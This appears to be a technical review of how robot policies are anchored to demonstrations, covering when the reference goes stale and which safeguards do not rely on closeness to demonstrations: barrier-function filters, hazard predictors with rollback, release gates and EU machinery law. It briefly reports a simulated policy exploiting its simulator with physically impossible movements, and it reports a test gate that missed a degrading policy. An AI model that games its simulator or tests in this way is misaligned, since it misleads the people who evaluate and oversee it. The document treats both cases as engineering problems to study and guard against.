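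IBRL succeeded in 19 of the 20 final trials and Q2RL in all 20. During training, however, the arm running IBRL twice pressed against the board so hard that it shut down with a fault. Q2RL had no such faults, and its early movements looked smoother. Two faults are too few to estimate a rate, and the methods differ in several ways, so the penalty may not explain the difference. But the final success rates alone would not have shown that the methods behaved differently during training.

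In a simulated door-opening task, a method with no tie to a cloned policy succeeded every time, while Q2RL succeeded 87% of the time. To succeed, the first method exploited the simulator with movements that a real hand could not make. Q2RL's hand grasped the handle and then opened the door, as in the demonstrations.

### When the reference policy becomes wrong

A stronger anchor is useful only while the reference policy's behaviour is worth keeping, and three kinds of change can make it no longer worth keeping. A change in appearance, such as fog on a lens, leaves the right action the same but alters the image the policy uses to infer it. A change in dynamics, such as a wet floor, alters what a command does. A change in the task, such as parts in a new place, changes which action is right.

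A setting that suppresses a rare harmful action also suppresses a rare necessary one of equal value. Suppose somebody moves the parts in a bin from the centre to one side, and the reference policy reaches to that side only once in a thousand attempts. If success is worth 1, the robot nearly always goes to the empty centre with λ = 1 and nearly always reaches to the side with λ = 0.1. These figures are the same as for the knock with the gripper.

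The bound on accidents still holds after the surroundings change, because both policies face the same new physics. However, the reference policy's old accident rate no longer applies. For example, a robot following the reference policy might drop one in 10,000 of the glasses it carries on a dry floor and one in 10 on a wet floor. A learner identical to the reference policy would also drop one in 10 on the wet floor. A learner that diverges from it by 0.1 nats could drop up to 26% on the wet floor, compared with up to 2.3% on the dry floor.

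The race car policy of As and colleagues parked correctly in simulation but overshot the target in reality, because the simulator modelled skidding poorly. After 20 practice runs, the car parked faster and more precisely. An anchor that kept its steering and throttle commands close to the original ones would probably have preserved much of the overshoot.

Tying the critic to old conditions can also prevent adaptation, even when the policy can still change. When Daneshmand and colleagues froze the critic, it kept scoring actions by what they would have achieved in the old simulator, and the robot never settled into a good gait under the new physics. The critic's final error was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when it could adapt.

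### Parts in a new place

Dodeja and colleagues tested how their real robot arm handled a change in the arrangement of parts. Its task was to take one part from each of two bins and put them in a tray. In the 50 demonstrations, each bin held a single part at its centre, and the cloned policy succeeded in 95% of trials with that arrangement. When each bin held two parts, both away from the centre, it succeeded in 35%.

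After up to two and a half hours of practice with the new arrangement, Q2RL succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and IBRL in none. The researchers reported the best version of each policy they evaluated, which probably makes both look slightly better than they were.

Q2RL recovered because its tie to the cloned policy varies from state to state. It assumes that demonstrators choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value. Taking logarithms and averaging over the policy's own actions gives

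Q(s, a) = V(s) + α ln π(a|s) + αH(s)

where V(s) is the reward the cloned policy goes on to earn from state s, H(s) measures how varied its actions are there, and α is set to 1. Q2RL keeps one copy of this estimate frozen to judge the cloned policy's actions. A second copy judges the learner's actions and improves with practice. At each step, the robot carries out whichever action has the higher estimate.

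In typical attempts after training, the robot used cloned actions to move between the bins and its own actions to grasp the parts. This is close to ideal because the robot kept the demonstrated behaviour where it still worked and replaced it where the arrangement had changed.

However, in any given state, the estimate gives the cloned policy's most likely action the highest value, even if that action doesn't suit the new scene. In this test, the researchers also estimated V from 50 attempts with the original arrangement, where the cloned policy almost always succeeded. The frozen copy therefore probably overrated the cloned actions, and the learner had to beat an outdated standard. New attempts by the cloned policy in the changed setting would have given a fairer standard.

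### Cues that work only in the recordings

When the demonstrations always show a single part at the centre of the bin, a cloned policy may learn either "reach for the part" or "reach for the centre", because both rules match the demonstrations equally well. The detour around the wine glass was ambiguous in the same way. The centre is a misleading cue because it predicts the demonstrator's action in the recordings but is not the reason for it. The kitting results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since two parts in a bin could also confuse a policy that looks for the part.

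A policy's own recent actions can mislead it in the same way. Suppose a recording has 1,000 commands, and the operator changes the command only 20 times. A policy that takes the previous command as input and repeats it matches the recording 98% of the time. But it does badly in use because it ignores the events that made the operator change the command. The robot may never start moving from rest, or may not stop when a hand is in its way.

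An anchor to such a policy penalizes the right response most heavily when the robot most needs to change what it is doing. If the reference policy repeats its last command with probability 98%, stopping at the right moment adds a penalty of at least 3.9 nats, while carrying on for another 100 commands (two seconds at 50 commands a second) adds only 2 nats.

More demonstrations of the same kind would not remove the problem, because repeating the last command would still match 98% of them. Practice can help because the robot sees what happens when it fails to react, but only if the reward reflects those consequences. Hiding past observations does not always help. Zeng and colleagues' policies did better with a long history of images because their demonstrators had acted on things the latest images did not show.

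### When the camera fails during a task

A robot's recent plans can be more reliable than its current view if something suddenly obscures the camera. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses those plans in a method called SALT. In the paper's simulations, the model SmolVLA predicts 50 actions, carries out 8 and then predicts 50 more. The 42 unused actions cover the same moments as the first 42 actions of the new prediction. If fog appears between the two predictions, the unused actions are still based on a clear image.

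SALT trains the model to reproduce those actions from the foggy image, and the model then generates a new chunk. The unused actions from that chunk become the next target, so the target changes as the task goes on. SALT adjusts 2,560 scale factors by at most about 16% each and resets them after every attempt.

Lee and colleagues tested SmolVLA on ten simulated tasks with four kinds of blur and one kind of fog that began partway through. It succeeded 71.5% of the time with clear images. The table shows its average success rate under the disruptions, grouped by what it learned from.

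| Training target | Success |
|---|---|
| None (model left unchanged) | 43.9% |
| Its own prediction from the disrupted image | 42.9% |
| The unused part of its earlier plan (SALT) | 53.2% |
| Its prediction from a clear image, unavailable in real use | 56.9% |

SALT recovered about a third of the lost performance. It also recovered about a third for a larger model, GR00T N1.7, raising success from 58.7% to 66.0%. The anchor had to match both the attempt and the timing. A clear-image plan from another attempt at the same task did not help, and neither did the right plan shifted by four actions.

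When the disruption was present from the start, SALT had no clear-image plan to use, and the success rate hardly changed (32.5% without SALT and 32.9% with it). On a real arm, the disruptions included switching off the lights and covering a camera with mesh. Average progress through three tasks rose from 0.49 to 0.61 with SALT, on a scale where 1 is completion. In the dark, no method made meaningful progress on a block-stacking task.

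SALT relies on the scene itself staying the same, because the earlier plan is still right only if it does. None of the disruptions moved an object or brought a person into view. If a hand entered the picture, SALT might treat it as another visual disruption and train the model to continue with a plan made before the hand appeared.

### A fixed anchor in unfamiliar buildings

*Remember, Replay, Adapt* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed reference with learning from failures. Its agents follow written instructions through simulated buildings they have not seen before. After each attempt, the agent learns from whether it succeeded and from up to two stored attempts whose outcomes people or another source have confirmed. The learning rule is called Prior-Anchored Adaptation.

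For each attempt, the rule calculates d, the average of ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] over the actions taken. With y = 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, training minimises

−ln[1/(1 + exp(−yd))] + β KL(reference‖learner)

The first term makes successful actions more likely and failed ones less likely, compared with the reference policy, and the second term is the anchor. The force of the first term is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(yd)), which is 0.5 before any learning. That value falls to 0.27 once the agent has made the actions of a successful attempt 2.7 times as likely, and to 0.12 at 7.4 times. A stored attempt therefore has less effect each time the agent learns from it.

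With this method, the success rate of the navigation model DUET rose from 47.0% to 69.8% on one set of unfamiliar buildings and from 52.5% to 58.4% on another. An older model, HAMT, improved only from 33.0% to 36.0% on the first set. Ding and colleagues report that their ablations confirm the anchor's stabilising role and that replaying both successes and failures helps. But two earlier methods that also learn from success and failure had already raised DUET's success rate to 66.5% and 68.1%, so most of the improvement probably comes from this feedback.

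Because this anchor uses KL(reference‖learner), it preserves old habits especially well, including bad ones. Suppose the reference policy turns left at a certain kind of junction 90% of the time, and left is wrong in the new building. The penalty for eliminating left turns would be infinite, compared with only 2.3 nats under the reverse divergence. A wrong turn in a simulated building is harmless, and the reported scores cover reaching the goal and the route taken, but not collisions.

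### Setting and changing the strength

Developers choose the anchor's strength by trial and error, and several methods then vary it during training or use. No method described here derives the right strength from a safety requirement.

| Method | What varies | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Penalty weight falls to zero | Number of training rounds |
| As and colleagues | Share of old data falls to zero | Number of episodes |
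| Dodeja and colleagues | Robot uses cloned or learned actions | Two estimates of value |
| Ding and colleagues | Force of each recorded outcome | Distance already moved from the reference policy |
| Lee and colleagues | Training towards the earlier plan begins | Sudden change in what the camera shows |

Anchoring a policy strongly early in training and weakly later is a sensible compromise for performance. On the simulated nut task, Q2RL, which kept its penalty throughout, succeeded 60% of the time after 100,000 steps, when IBRL was still at zero. After 500,000 steps, IBRL had reached 94% and Q2RL 81%. Dodeja and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can keep a policy from perfect success.

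Zou and colleagues typically reduce the penalty weight linearly from 1 to 0, although they also give a range of 0.05 to 0.2. With a squared-distance penalty, a linear reduction loosens the anchor slowly at first and then quickly, because the best deviation is inversely proportional to the weight. If the weight falls from 1 to 0 over 1,000 rounds and the critic keeps scoring actions the same way, that deviation is twice its initial size by round 500, ten times by round 900 and a hundred times by round 990. PPO's limit on each update slows this growth in practice, but a developer who had watched 900 uneventful rounds would still have seen little of what the robot might do in the last 100.

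A timetable makes sense for As and colleagues because they know from the start that their simulator's physics are wrong. But if an anchor is there to prevent harm, the reason for it still applies after a set number of rounds.

Q2RL varies the strength of the tie to the cloned policy by state, so it needs no timetable, but it depends on the critic's value estimates. If the critic overestimates even one action, the robot can prefer that action to a safe cloned one. This is probably why IBRL, whose critic starts from random values, failed completely on the peg task when it had no demonstrations to learn from during practice.

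SALT's trigger detects changes in the image, but it cannot detect whether the old plan is still right. With SmolVLA, it went off in 26.5% of attempts that had no disruption. These false alarms did little damage, since SmolVLA's success rate with clear images fell only from 71.5% to 70.5%. With GR00T, the trigger failed to go off in 246 of 1,000 disrupted attempts, most of which had motion blur or fog.

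Ding and colleagues come closer, because a confirmed failure is evidence that something is wrong. Their agent asks for the outcome only when its choices along the route were uncertain on average, and otherwise predicts for itself whether it succeeded. A confidently wrong agent may therefore never ask. A failure label also does not show which decision caused the failure, or whether the reference policy would have made the same decision.

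None of these methods directly tests whether the reference policy still works. Developers could test this by running the frozen copy from time to time. A copy that normally succeeds 95% of the time will fail at least three of five independent attempts only about 0.1% of the time. If its success rate has fallen to 35%, as in the changed bins, it will do so 76% of the time. The check would be quick for short tasks, but it would miss a change that makes the work dangerous without making it fail, and it requires running a policy that may have become unsafe.

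## Safeguards that do not rely on closeness to demonstrations

An anchor controls harm only indirectly. Engineers can also block commands that would move the arm somewhere dangerous, monitor it for signs of trouble as it works, or test each new policy before release. These safeguards can work even when the demonstrations are unsafe or out of date, but they need information that an anchor doesn't need, such as where the obstacles are or which events count as harm.

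### Keeping the robot inside a safe set

A control barrier function is a formula h(x) that is positive when the robot's state x is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. The robot may do anything that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose h is the distance between a gripper and a wall, and α is 2 per second. At 10 cm from the wall, the gripper may approach at up to 20 cm per second. At 1 cm the limit is 2 cm per second, and at the wall it may not approach at all. After t seconds the distance is at least exp(−αt) times its starting value, so it never reaches zero.

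A filter can enforce this rule on any policy by replacing each command with the closest one that obeys it. The filter minimises a squared distance, like the anchor in Xu and colleagues' cable-plugging system, but the rule is a hard constraint, so no reward can outweigh it.

The guarantee holds only if h describes the real hazard, the engineers know how commands change the state, the robot can measure that state, and the motors can always carry out some permitted command. A filter that tracks only the gripper's position would not stop a trailing cable from sweeping a cup off the table.

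Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, worked out when a copied policy inherits such a guarantee. Their demonstrator is a control program that knows the exact state and obeys a stricter version of the rule. A network learns to reproduce its commands from camera images. The proof sets three conditions:

- Every point on the edge of the safe set lies within a distance r₁ of a training example.
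- At the training examples, the copy's commands differ from the demonstrator's by at most M.
- Near the edge, the copy's command changes by at most L per unit of change in the state.

If the demonstrator's safety margin is large enough, the robot stays in a slightly larger set, where

h(x) ≥ −(Lr + M)²/(2αφ)

Here r is r₁ plus the width of the band around the edge where the third condition holds, and φ sets part of the demonstrator's margin. With L = 5, r = 0.02, M = 0.1, α = 1 and φ = 2, h can fall to −0.01. If both r and M double, h can fall to −0.04.

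The proof works because a robot can leave the safe set only by crossing its edge, where it is always close to an example of the demonstrator steering back. Errors may compound inside the set without affecting the guarantee. In simulations of a balancing pendulum and a car on a track, the copies took noticeably different paths from the demonstrator's but never left the safe set. This kind of safety therefore did not require staying close to the demonstrator's path. For the car, Cosner and colleagues used margins that were probably too small for the theorem to apply, so that result is only experimental.

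The condition on the data is hard to meet for a robot arm. A pendulum's state has two variables, angle and speed, so the edge of its safe set is a curve that a modest number of examples can cover. An arm with seven joints has 14 such variables, so the edge of its safe set has 13 dimensions. Covering it with ten examples along each dimension would take 10¹³ examples. Ordinary demonstrations also contain few examples near the edge, because careful operators stay away from it.

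### Steering around obstacles

A filter's correction can prevent a collision but leave the robot somewhere the policy can't finish the task from. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small network to both avoid collisions and finish the task. The VLA stays frozen, and its action chunk serves as a suggested path. At every step, the network receives this path, the arm's position, and the location and size of nearby obstacles, and chooses the actual command. It learns in simulation from rewards for finishing the task and following the path, and a penalty for collisions.

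The table shows simulated results with fixed obstacles. The filter is a control barrier function that uses exact obstacle positions and is applied to the same VLA, π0.5. Success means finishing without a collision.

| Task | Measure | π0.5 alone | With filter | With VLA-Stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | Collisions | 87.8% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| | Success | 3.3% | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| Put objects in a container | Collisions | 59.0% | 26.4% | 17.6% |
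| | Success | 0.0% | 35.1% | 57.8% |
| Stack cubes | Collisions | 73.2% | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| | Success | 17.3% | 23.3% | 51.4% |

In theory, the filter should prevent every collision, but more than a fifth of attempts still included one. The filter corrected the motion of the gripper and the parts of the arm most likely to hit something, and the developers tuned it so that attempts would succeed without collisions. The assumptions behind the theoretical guarantee evidently did not hold for the whole arm.

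In tests on a real arm, across two tasks with fixed and moving obstacles, VLA-Stem reduced collision rates from 73–100% to 20–40% and raised success rates from 0–20% to 47–60%. Each combination had only 15 trials, so even the lowest collision rate, three in 15, is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 48%. An extra camera located the obstacles by printed tags, so the network would have no way to avoid an untagged hand. VLA-Stem is a large improvement in a deliberately difficult setting, but it still hits obstacles often and does not guarantee that the arm will avoid them.

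Staying close to the VLA's path was still useful. Without the path and the reward for following it, the network never picked up the cube. The success rate in the container task with moving obstacles also depended on how the developers measured closeness. It was 14.5% when they penalised the difference between each command and the VLA's command for the same moment, as a typical action anchor does. It was 59.5% when they measured distance from the path and ignored timing, which let the arm wait for an obstacle to pass.

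Filters can also make a task nearly impossible. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested one in simulation on picking up an onion that stood among bottles. The filter kept pushing the gripper away from the bottles, and therefore from the onion, until time ran out. Success fell from 81.3% to 1.3%. On a difficult task with an apple, the filter increased the benchmark's score for unwanted contact from 65.9 to 89.3.

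### Predicting hazards and backing away

Filters need a formula for danger, which is hard to write for events such as a cup slipping from a gripper. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to recognise developing hazards from camera images, the arm's position and the VLA's proposed action. The network estimates how likely a hazard is and how soon it will happen, with separate estimates for the robot (collisions, getting stuck, uncontrolled motion) and for objects (dropping, toppling or disturbing them).

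About once a second, another network chooses whether to continue, save the arm's current position as a safe waypoint, or return to an earlier waypoint. After a return, the VLA generates a new action chunk, which may avoid the hazard because the VLA samples its actions at random.

The table compares methods on 24 simulated tasks with the VLA π0. SAFE is an earlier detector that predicts failure from the VLA's internal activity.

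| Method | Success | Attempts with a robot hazard | Attempts with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New sample without moving back | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| SAFE, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
| SAFE, then move back | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Moving the arm back mattered because a new action often can't free it once it is wedged. SAFE was slightly better at preventing robot hazards, but its warnings about objects often came only after the object had fallen. In tests on real arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 attempts per task, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% on average.

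Rollback restores the arm's position but cannot undo a broken glass, spilled coffee or an injury. Lou and colleagues acknowledge this and count such changes as hazards or failures. The risk therefore has to be predicted before the harm occurs, but decisions are one second apart, and an arm moving at 25 cm per second travels 25 cm in that time. The waypoints also have no formal safety certificate, since "safe" means only that the predicted risk was low.

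Practice may make rollback less effective, because a policy that has learned to do a task the same way every time will probably propose the same motion again after the robot moves back. The robot could then call a person, as the pessimistic imitator does when its models disagree, but only if it can wait safely.

### How an anchor can keep a monitor valid

SAFE's statistical guarantee covers only false alarms, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues explain in the survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026). Suppose developers record the highest risk score in each of 99 successful attempts and set the alarm just above the 95th lowest. If later successful attempts come from the same distribution, at most 5% of them will trigger the alarm. The calibration uses no failures, so it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses.

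Updating the policy can break even this limited guarantee, because the robot starts visiting different states. An anchor helps because the earlier bound on accidents applies to any event in an attempt, including a false alarm or a hazard the monitor misses. The table shows how common each could become after an update if, when developers validated the monitor, false alarms occurred in 5% of all attempts and missed hazards in 0.1%.

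| Divergence of the whole attempt | Highest rate of false alarms | Highest rate of missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 nats | 17% | 3.7% |

These limits hold only if the monitor and the surroundings stay the same. SafeLoop's predictor is separate from the VLA, so updating the VLA doesn't change it. SAFE's scores are based on the VLA's internal activity, so an update can change them even if the robot behaves as before. Developers also have to measure divergence from the policy they validated, not from the most recent one. A tight anchor can then delay the need for new validation, but even a divergence of 0.1 nats allows missed hazards to become 37 times as common.

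### Testing each new policy before release

Developers can also use a release gate, which tests the updated policy itself rather than screening individual experiences as MCVL does. In *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a VLA practise in simulation for several rounds. After each round, they tested the new policy and its predecessor from the same 200 fresh starting positions. The new policy replaced the old one only if it succeeded at least as often.

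The gate helped when training made the policy worse. When the policy was trained to imitate its own successes, average success on one set of tasks fell from 59.3% to 45.5% over six rounds without the gate, but only from 60.2% to 58.0% with it. In the worst run without the gate, success fell to 1.2%, while in the matching gated run it was 55.1%.

But 200 attempts give a noisy comparison. When the training method stayed the same, the measured difference between a policy and its predecessor had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. A policy that is truly 3.4 points worse would therefore pass about one time in six. Small losses can also add up, because the policy that passes becomes the standard for the next test. One of the gates that Wang and colleagues tried prevents this by rejecting any policy that scores more than 5 points below either its predecessor or the original policy.

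In one run, a gate missed a serious fault. The policy's success rate in practice attempts fell from 58% to 32% and then to 10%, while it kept scoring about 65% in the gate's tests. The robot samples its actions at random during practice but takes the most likely ones in the tests, which may explain the difference. On a physical robot, the failed practice attempts would have been real movements. Wang and colleagues excluded this run's later rounds from their comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning.

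This gate measures only success, so a rougher policy that succeeds more often could pass it. Zhou and colleagues describe stricter statistical tests. High Confidence Policy Improvement limits the probability of accepting a policy whose average reward is below a chosen threshold. The Seldonian framework tests specific constraints on behaviour and returns no policy if the evidence is insufficient.

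As with the accident rates discussed earlier, such tests need many attempts when violations are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1% takes 299 attempts without a violation. The system of Gu and colleagues releases a new policy after five successful attempts. At the same confidence level, five attempts without a violation rule out only violation rates above 45%.

Repeated testing raises the requirement further. Zhou and colleagues note that the risks of successive rounds can add up, and that developers need to control errors in repeated selection separately. To keep the total chance of a wrong approval below 5% over 100 updates, developers could allow 0.05% for each. Every update would then need 757 clean attempts, or about 38 hours of robot time for a three-minute task. An unsafe policy could cause harm during those tests.

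Checking how far a policy has changed takes much less work, because the robot doesn't have to move. Cui and colleagues do this in FailBank. While the policy acts, a filter records corrections to its actions without applying them. Training uses the helpful corrections, along with successful actions that needed none. Developers then run the new policy on a fixed set of recorded observations. They accept it only if its prediction error stays within a set limit and the first action in each chunk differs from the original policy's by no more than a set distance on average.

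This turns an anchor with a fixed reference into a check before release. Like other averaged penalties, it can miss a large change in a rare situation, because a shift of 20 mm in one observation out of 100 adds only 0.2 mm to the average. It also doesn't measure changes to the later actions in the chunk.

The results below are averages over ten simulated tasks. Contact cost is the benchmark's measure of unwanted contact, excluding any already present at the start.

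| Method | Success, π0.5 | Contact cost, π0.5 | Success, π0 | Contact cost, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 66.0% | 47.8 | 47.5% | 10.6 |
| Filter in use | 49.1% | 29.0 | 44.9% | 6.3 |
| FailBank, no filter in use | 74.5% | 30.8 | 54.4% | 8.1 |

FailBank kept most of the filter's reduction in contact without the filter's loss of success. Including the successful uncorrected actions in training seems to have helped. On one onion task, it left success at 89% but lowered the contact cost from 20.9 to 16.5. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the release check. The deployed robot also has no filter to stop a dangerous command, so training tends to reduce contact but does not enforce a limit on it.

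### What machinery law and robot standards require

The European Union's main safety law for such robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, so the older Machinery Directive still governs new machines in December 2026.

The European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that an independent third party must assess. Two involve "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in.

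The law defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. If a learning policy only plugs in cables, and a conventional safety controller limits the arm's speed and force, the policy therefore does not appear to fall into either category. If the manufacturer relied on the policy and its anchor to keep the arm away from people, the policy probably would. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety system separate from the part that learns. The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is less clear how the rule treats a policy that stays fixed between occasional updates.

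*The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the trade association for European agricultural machinery, explains that the manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover how a self-evolving machine will behave once it is on the market, especially where it will move and which tasks it will do. Software that makes decisions for a safety function must record data about each decision.

An update is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan or foresee it. It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk enough to require certain further protection, such as guards that require changing the safety control system. Planned learning does not meet this definition, so the manufacturer has to consider its effects in advance.

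A second law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this law makes the Machinery Regulation, instead of the EU's AI Act, the main technical framework for AI that performs safety functions in machines. Manufacturers will have to follow that framework once the Machinery Regulation applies in January 2027. Detailed standards are still in development. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until the EU publishes harmonised standards, manufacturers must assess risks against current technical standards and should also consider the state of science and technology.

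The obvious standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025, which replaced the 2011 edition. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding cell. The standard requires developers to identify hazards and reduce their risks, and it sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. For robots that share a space with people, it also addresses the force and pressure of contact. An ISO standard is not law, but manufacturers can use it to support their risk assessment.

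Closeness to demonstrations alone is unlikely to satisfy either the Regulation or the standard. Both address particular hazards and the measures that control them, and a divergence of 0.1 nats does not show how hard an arm can hit someone or whether it will stop in time. A manufacturer could use an anchor as supporting evidence that tests of an earlier policy still apply to an updated one, but only if it had those tests and a bound on divergence tight enough for the hazards they covered.
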